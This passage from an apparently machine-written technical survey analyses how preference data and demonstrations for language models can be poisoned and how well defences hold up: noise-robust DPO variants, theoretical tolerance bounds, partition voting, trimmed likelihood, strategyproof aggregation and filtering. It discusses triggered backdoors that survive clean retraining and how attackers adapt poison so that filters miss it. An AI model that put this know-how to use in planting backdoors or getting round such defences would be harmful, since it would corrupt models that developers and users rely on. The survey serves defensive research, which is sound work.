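rDPO removed about three quarters of the damage from random flips. When the flips were chosen, it did two to four times as badly as DPO with no defence, even though it was given the exact flip rate. The topic example suggests why. At a flip rate of 30%, the correction multiplies every majority's distance from one half by 2.5. Where fewer than 30% of the labels are right, the corrected share of right labels falls below zero. No finite reward difference can match a negative share, so training keeps pushing the reward difference in the wrong direction.

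Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. This should help when those pairs have false labels. But once the learner has started to fit the attacker's labels, pairs with true labels that contradict them also have a high loss, so they get less weight too.

WDPO and KLDPO guard against differences between the people who supplied the preferences and those who will use the model. They were the most stable of these methods, but they moved the policy almost as far from the clean one without an attack as with one. This is a serious drawback for a developer who expects few malicious labels.

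Flipping 30% of the labels is a severe test, and a linear learner is far simpler than a language model. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from a language model. The paper poisoned HH-RLHF with triggered prompts and reversed preferences, then trained Llama-2-7b on it with several methods. The trigger lowered the answers' reward-model scores by an average of 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 with rDPO. Correcting for the overall flip rate is unlikely to help, because nearly all the labels are false on the small set of prompts that contain the trigger. With IPO, a variant that uses a squared loss, the drop was only 22.7 points, but the answers without the trigger also differed more from those of a model trained on clean data.

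### Robustness to altered test data

Another approach, robust learning, prepares a model for inputs that an adversary will alter after training. The learner assumes that its training data is clean and that future inputs may differ from it by up to a certain distance, then minimises the worst error such changes could cause. A spam filter trained this way might still work when spammers misspell their usual words.

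Mei and Zhu argue that this does not defend against poisoning, because a poisoned training set violates the assumption from the start. The learner therefore protects the wrong model. Suppose poisoning has moved a learned threshold from 500 to 600, and the learner also guards against inputs that shift by up to 10. The extra protection will cover inputs between 590 and 610, but the learner will still mislabel everything from 500 to 589. Mei and Zhu add that guarding against further changes to already poisoned data is likely to make the model needlessly insensitive.

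Tuning a defence can also depend on a hidden assumption that some data is clean. Chowdhury and colleagues choose the flip rate by cross-validation, testing each candidate value on pairs held out from training. If the held-out pairs come from the same poisoned dataset, three quarters of those on the attacked topic will also be false. The flip rate that scores best may then be the one that best reproduces the attack. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning every method on clean validation data, which a developer under attack may not have.

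### What additional annotators can reveal

Noise corrections are still useful. Honest annotators disagree on about a quarter of pairs, so nearly all the wrong labels in a typical dataset are probably honest mistakes. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons, 30% of them flipped at random, and compared its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels. The model trained on the noisy data won 34.5% of the time with DPO, 40.0% with rDPO and 55.1% with their own method, where 50% means equal quality.

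Concentrated flips are also easier to detect when several people label each pair. Suppose honest annotators agree with each other 73% of the time, and a second, honest annotator relabels all 1,000 pairs in the example. Across the whole dataset, the attack lowers agreement only from 73% to about 71.6%, a drop that could be due to chance. On the attacked topic, the second annotator should agree with about 15 of the 40 labels instead of 29. Chance typically moves that number by only about three, so the topic would stand out.

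Checking only ten pairs per topic would be much less reliable. The attacked topic would average about four agreements, but an unattacked topic would also have four or fewer about 3% of the time. With 25 topics, there is about an even chance that at least one unattacked topic would look suspicious. The developer also has to group the pairs in a way that isolates the attacker's topic, which may be hard without knowing what the attacker wants.

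*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses several labels per pair to estimate each annotator's reliability together with the most likely true preference. This should expose an annotator who is often wrong. But one who labels 400 pairs and reverses only 30 would still agree with honest colleagues about 70% of the time. To catch this person, the developer would have to estimate reliability separately for each topic.

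Removing unreliable annotators also has side effects. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that dropping highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Such a filter removes honest people with unsettled opinions but can miss an attacker whose fixed rule makes their answers perfectly consistent.

Extra labels also help less when annotators make the same mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who work under the same conditions may develop correlated biases, so ten of them can provide only as much information as far fewer independent annotators. Collusion is an extreme case, because an accomplice who gives the second label will confirm a false first label instead of exposing it.

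The difficulty of the attack also depends on how the developer assigns pairs to annotators. If pairs are assigned at random and each gets one label, an attacker who wants to flip 30 of the 40 needs to control about three quarters of the workforce. One person can do it alone if they label most of the pairs on the topic, which can happen when annotators write their own prompts, as they did for harmless-base. A dataset's publisher can flip any label, and a team that downloads the dataset often has only one label per pair and no record of who chose it.

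## Defences that assume a malicious teacher

A developer who suspects sabotage can assume that most of the data come from honest people and that the rest may contain anything. Some defences built on this assumption guarantee a result against every attack, known or unknown, within a given poison budget. Researchers have also proved, under the same assumption, that some budgets are too large for any defence.

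### How much malicious data a learner can tolerate

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, consider a learner that draws random examples of an unknown rule and must reach an error rate below ε. On each draw, an adversary gets to supply the example with probability β. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution of honest examples and the learner's current state, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li prove that no learner can be sure of success unless

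$$\beta<\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

An error rate below 10% requires the malicious share of the data to stay below one eleventh, or about 9.1%. Neither more data nor a better algorithm can raise this limit.

The proof describes two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose a spam filter has to choose between two rules that both treat lottery offers as spam and personal letters as legitimate. Rule A also treats newsletters as spam and adverts as legitimate, while rule B does the opposite. If rule A is true, 100 honest examples of spam contain 90 lottery offers and ten newsletters, and the attacker adds ten adverts marked as spam. If rule B is true, the honest examples contain 90 lottery offers and ten adverts, and the attacker adds ten newsletters. The learner sees the same 110 emails either way. The attacker adds to the legitimate examples in the same way, so the data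 favour neither rule. Choosing the wrong one misclassifies 10% of real spam.

Kearns and Li also show that a learner can succeed if β is below ε/4, or 2.5% in this example, by choosing a rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large sample, though finding such a rule may take far too long. For rules that require several features to be present or absent together, they prove that an efficient learner of this kind could get close to the best possible tolerance only with a better approximation method for set cover, the problem that also makes small teaching sets hard to find. Random label errors are much less harmful, because many learners can tolerate any rate of them below one half with enough data.

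These limits apply to the error rate over all inputs, which can hide an attack on a few. The 0.5% of pairs that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model is well below 2.5%. But if a topic accounts for 0.1% of prompts, a model can get all of them wrong and still have an error rate of 0.1%. To rule that out, the developer needs ε to be at most 0.1%, which requires a malicious share below 0.1%. A trigger that never appears in ordinary inputs adds nothing to the error rate, so no limit of this kind rules out a backdoor.

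### Attackers who choose which examples to corrupt

In Kearns and Li's model, the attacker controls a random selection of examples, much as an annotator sees randomly assigned pairs. A dataset's publisher can look at all the examples before choosing which to control. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask how much this choice helps an attacker against the best efficient learner.

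An attacker who chooses which examples to corrupt gains almost nothing over one who corrupts a random selection if the learner has to work for every possible distribution of examples. Any class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn under random corruption is also efficiently learnable under chosen corruption, at the same corruption rate and with about 1% more error in relative terms. The choice can matter much more if the learner only has to work for one known distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are classes that an efficient learner can handle with random corruption at a certain rate, but cannot learn even to 51% accuracy with chosen corruption at a thousandth of that rate. The same result holds for any other fixed ratio between the two rates. With unlimited computing time, the difference largely disappears.

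Blanc and colleagues find that the gap is only about a factor of two for learners that ignore contradictions. The output of such a learner does not change when someone adds the same example twice with opposite labels. The threshold learner that counts errors has this property, because the two copies together add one error to every threshold. DPO lacks it, because opposite labels on the same pair of answers pull the reward difference towards zero. Selection reduced the poison that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed against DPO by about three quarters, but an attacker might gain less from selection against a different learner.

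### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison it takes to change the prediction for a single input. Let *n* be the number of random clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to get this input right with a certain probability. They conjecture that, in a training set of *N* examples, an attacker can reduce any learner to guessing by inserting or removing a number of examples of the order of

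$$\frac{N}{n}$$

The threshold learner fits this well. Suppose again that the clean data contain every integer from 1 to 1,000 once and the true threshold is 500. A learner can determine the label of 900 once it has drawn a positive example between 500 and 900, which takes about 2.5 random draws. *N*/*n* is 401, and an attacker must add 402 falsely labelled copies of 900 to reverse its label. To determine the label of 500, the learner has to draw 500 itself, which takes 1,000 draws on average. *N*/*n* is then 1, so the attacker needs two falsely labelled copies.

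The teaching dimension of this class is two, whichever integer the attacker cares about. Two poisoned examples are enough to change the learner's answer for the integer 500, although dividing *N* by two would suggest that it can tolerate about 500 of them. A helpful teacher can pick the most informative examples even if they are rare, but *n* depends on how often useful examples turn up by chance. The conjecture therefore predicts that an attacker needs the least poison on subjects that the clean data rarely cover.

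Wang, Levine and Feizi work out three cases. In the first, the inputs already fall into groups and the learner only has to match each group with its label. In the second, every input has an unrelated label, so the learner has to memorise them all. In the third, the classes form round, equally wide clouds (Gaussian distributions). For the third case, they prove a lower bound on *n* and an amount of poison that is always enough. The two are inversely proportional, as the conjecture predicts, but the proof doesn't rule out a much larger *n*.

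A noisier task shows that this gap matters. Suppose the learner has to answer one yes-or-no question, and 55% of honest labels are "yes". The learner needs about 160 random labels for the majority to be right 90% of the time, so with 100,000 labels, *N*/*n* is about 600. But the full dataset has 10,000 more "yes" labels than "no" labels, so an attacker has to insert about 10,000 false labels to overturn a simple majority. The discrepancy between these two numbers grows as honest opinion gets closer to an even split. The conjecture therefore can't hold with the same constant for every task, and it may underestimate how much poison a learner can tolerate when honest people often disagree, as they do about preferences.

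### Voting over separate parts of the data

Deep Partition Aggregation, an earlier method by Levine and Feizi, comes close to the conjectured limit. It assigns each example to one of *k* parts using a fixed function of the example's content, trains a separate model on each part, and has the models vote on every new input. An attacker who inserts or removes one example affects only one part, and so changes at most one vote.

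If 100 parts vote 70 to 30, inserting or removing up to 19 examples leaves a majority of at least 51 to 49, whatever the examples contain and however well the attacker knows the learner. This guarantee is called a certificate. It stops at 19 because a 20th change could produce a tie. A label flip counts as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another that may belong to a different part, so the certificate covers only nine flips.

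The developer has to run 100 models for every answer, and each has learned from only 1% of the data, which lowers its accuracy. Wang, Levine and Feizi reduced this loss in image classifiers by training them on randomly altered copies of the images. Each model then needed half as much data for the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as much on a set of traffic signs, so the data could be split into more parts. At similar accuracy, the number of changes the vote could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs.

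Voting would be easy to apply to a reward model that only has to choose the better of two answers. But the developer would have to split the data into many parts, because even a unanimous vote can withstand changes to only half of them. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the 212 poisoned pairs count as 424 changes, so the developer would need at least 848 parts with about 50 pairs each. Their reward model agreed with the annotators on only about three quarters of test pairs after training on the whole dataset, so models trained on 50 pairs would rarely be unanimous. To certify an answer against the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, a developer would have to pretrain at least 500 models.

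A certificate for individual comparisons would not automatically cover a policy trained on them. The policy learns from many comparisons, and an attacker may be able to change enough of the uncertified ones to alter its behaviour.

### Reward learning that discards the worst-fitting pairs

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) developed RLHF methods that have a guarantee and do not split the data. They assume an attacker who sees the whole preference dataset and can change both the labels and the response features in up to a fraction ε of the pairs.

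The learner first filters out pairs with unusual features, because the attacker may have altered features as well as labels. The main step is trimmed maximum likelihood, in which the learner fits a reward model, sets aside the share ε of pairs whose labels are least likely under the model, refits it to the rest, and repeats until the fit hardly improves. The learner then trains a policy with a reinforcement learning method that is also robust to corrupted data. When the data cover some features poorly, it looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward model that fits the data.

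The guarantee limits how much reward the policy loses compared with the best policy. How quickly this limit shrinks as ε shrinks depends on what the developer assumes about the data.

| Assumption about the data | Limit grows in proportion to | Effect of halving ε on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| They cover every feature well | nearly ε | nearly halves it |
| They cover the features that matter for comparing a good policy with others | the fourth root of ε, when ε is small | lowers it by 16% |
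| The same, with an extra condition on the good policy's average features | the square root of ε | lowers it by 29% |

The strongest assumption is hard to meet with a language model. The theorem requires a coverage constant of at least 5ε. For single responses with feature vectors no longer than 1, this constant cannot exceed 4 divided by the number of features, because the average squared length of the feature differences is at most 4 and is spread over all the features. With 4,096 features, ε can be at most 0.02%, or about 31 of the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF.

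Trimming can also discard the wrong labels. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, the attacker flips 30 of the 40 labels on one topic. If no other pair gives information about this topic, a learner told to discard 3% of the data can get the best fit by keeping the 30 false labels and discarding the ten true ones. The theorem doesn't rule this out. If the two answers differ by one unit in the topic's feature in each of those 40 pairs, and have the same value in every other pair, the coverage constant is at most 0.04, while the theorem requires 0.15.

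Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a large grid world with a linear reward, and leave language models to future work. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the problem to multiple agents.

### Annotators who want a different model

A developer can try to remove the incentive to give false labels instead of identifying them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each annotator has their own reward function and may misreport it to pull the policy towards what they want. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting.

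Standard methods that maximise total reward are not strategyproof. Suppose Ann cares only about accuracy and Ben only about brevity. Answer *a* scores ½ on both, while answer *b* scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on brevity. If both are honest, *a* wins with a total reward of 1, against ¾ for *b*. If Ann pretends to dislike brevity as much as she likes accuracy, her report cancels Ben's preference for brevity and the method chooses *b*, which raises Ann's reward from ½ to ¾ and leaves Ben with nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single annotator can destroy almost all the policy's value by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

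They prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method, meaning one that completely removes the incentive to misreport, may achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible total reward with *k* annotators. With 40 annotators, that could be only 2.5%. The proof relies on a classic result about voting, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular annotator or always choose between the same two options.

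Their own method accepts a small incentive to lie. It fits a separate reward model for each annotator and takes the median of each weight. If four annotators have weights of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 on some feature and a fifth reports 100, the average is 20.8 but the median is 1.1. The method also allows for uncertainty in each weight and chooses the policy with the best worst case. With *d* features and *n* pairs per annotator, the most anyone can gain by lying is of the order of

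$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where κ is larger if the annotator's pairs cover some of the possible policies badly. The guarantee assumes linear rewards and that the policy can vary each feature independently of the others. This second assumption is doubtful for text, where, for example, a more detailed answer is usually longer.

A separate bound on the policy's total loss contains a term of order √(*d*/*k*), where *d* is the number of features and *k* is the number of annotators. Ignoring constants, the term is about 10 for 4,096 features and 40 annotators, and it falls below 1 only when annotators outnumber features.

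Strategyproofness also gives limited protection, because it only removes the incentive to lie. Someone who wants a harmful model will favour harmful answers even when labelling honestly. The median limits that person's influence, since one annotator can't move it far when the others broadly agree, but someone who works under many names could still control it. The theory also assumes that a dishonest annotator labels every pair according to one false reward function, so it doesn't cover someone who picks individual labels to flip after seeing the pairs.

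### Checking against a small trusted set

A developer may be able to verify a few examples carefully, but not enough to train on. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, use such examples to find errors in the rest of the data. Their method looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make the trained model label all the trusted items correctly, and passes the changed examples to human experts. This is a machine teaching problem with the defender as the teacher. Like the attacker's problem, it nests one minimisation inside another, and they replace it with a continuous approximation. They report that the method worked on artificial and real data.

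In the threshold example, an attacker can move the learned threshold from 500 to 600 by flipping the labels of the 51 integers from 549 to 599. Suppose the defender knows that 550 is positive. Restoring two of the flipped labels is enough to bring the threshold back to 500, though 49 false labels remain in the data. This smallest repair is not unique, which is why the experts have to check. Restoring one false label and wrongly changing 499 to positive would also make the model classify 550 as positive.

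If the trusted item were 700 instead, the method would detect no poisoning, because the poisoned model already labels 700 correctly. Trusted examples help only where they overlap with the attack. A random set of 100 trusted pairs has a 98% chance of including at least one on a topic that makes up 4% of the data, but only about a 10% chance if the topic makes up 0.1%. Such a set will almost never include a secret trigger.

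### Filtering demonstrations

Demonstrations offer more to check than single labels, because each one contains a whole sequence of actions. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) gives every demonstration a weight and learns the weights together with the policy. For any set of weights, the learner chooses the most random policy that matches the average features of the weighted demonstrations. It then adjusts the weights to make this policy as predictable as possible. Demonstrations that contradict the others make the policy less predictable, so the learner gives them less weight. The developer has to specify the minimum number of trustworthy demonstrations in advance.

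On a grid of 25 cells, the method gave full weight to two correct demonstrations and none to adversarial or random ones. The policy's accuracy was 100% with correct demonstrations alone, 83% when adversarial ones were added and 92% when random ones were added. In two simple control tasks, Mountain-Car and Acrobot, the method's performance stayed the same as long as adversarial demonstrations were in the minority, while ordinary cloning got worse. Once adversarial demonstrations outnumbered the correct ones, all the methods performed close to randomly. The method could still identify random demonstrations when they were in the majority, because they are inconsistent with each other.

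The method therefore rewards consistency, and a consistent attacker may escape detection. The car-racing attack by Kalra and colleagues changed only the images and left all the demonstrated actions correct. Hussein and colleagues did not test such an attack, but their method would have little disagreement to detect.

*Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) compares demonstrations with a trusted set instead of with each other, and tries to keep the good parts of bad ones. The method cuts each demonstration into two or three parts. A classifier accepts or rejects each part according to how much its actions and path differ from the trusted demonstrations. If a rejected part earned nearly as much reward as a trusted one, the method accepts it, since it may show a new but valid way to do the task. This last step requires a reward function, which developers who rely on demonstrations often lack.

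Dasgupta tested the method with 1,000 demonstrations of LunarLander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The attacker altered 30%, 60% or 90% of the demonstrations, and changed 30%, 60% or 90% of the actions in each altered demonstration. The table shows the median reward for some of these attacks when each demonstration was cut in two.

| Where the attacker changed actions | Demonstrations altered | Actions altered in each | Reward before repair | Reward after repair |
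|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 30% | 90% | 269 | 269 |
| At the end | 60% | 60% | −17 | 270 |
| At the end | 90% | 90% | −528 | 269 |
| At the beginning | 60% | 30% | −228 | 269 |
| At the beginning | 90% | 90% | −549 | 269 |
| At points chosen with the learner's gradients | 90% | 30% | 131 | 261 |
| At points chosen with the learner's gradients | 90% | 90% | −338 | 269 |

Altering 30% of the demonstrations did no harm even without a defence. After larger attacks, the method always restored the reward to at least 261, but most of this benefit seems to come from the trusted demonstrations. In 12 of the 18 larger attacks, the classifier rejected both halves of each demonstration, and the reward after repair was always 268.76, presumably the reward of a policy trained only on the trusted set. In the other six, the method kept half of each demonstration, and the reward ranged from 8 points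 below that to 9 points above it. Discarding all the untrusted data would have worked about as well in this game. Keeping the good parts would matter more if the trusted set were too small to learn from.

The attacker who used gradients had access to the learner's network and rewards, but neither kind of attack was designed to get past the classifier. Dasgupta expects a capable attacker to adapt once the original attacks stop working.

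### Filters and clean retraining for language models

The classifier in the LunarLander experiment accepted fewer than 10% of the altered demonstrations, but it also rejected many good ones. A filter with a similar catch rate could help against a fixed attack on preference data. Suppose it removes 90% of the poisoned pairs and 5% of the clean ones from a dataset like Rando and Tramèr's, with 212 poisoned pairs among 42,500. It would remove about 191 poisoned pairs and 2,114 clean ones. The 21 remaining poisoned pairs would be only 0.05% of the data, and Pathmanathan and colleagues saw no clear benefit from selection even at 0.1%.

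An attacker who knows about the filter can submit more poison or make it resemble clean data. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor and the filter removes 90% of the poison, the attacker has to submit about 2,500, which is still a tiny share of a large corpus. If the poison resembles ordinary text so closely that the filter can't reject it without also rejecting much of the clean data, the attacker no longer needs to submit ten times as many documents.

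A developer can use clean retraining without finding the poison, but needs data that the attacker hasn't touched. To write examples that contradict a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues did, the developer must also know what the backdoor makes the model do. They drew their poison at random rather than choosing it to survive retraining.

Clean preference training removed the visible effect of Sanderson and colleagues' SFT backdoor, but an attacker who also poisons the preference data can preserve that effect. The file-path backdoor, planted through poisoned pretraining text, survived even though all the later data were clean.
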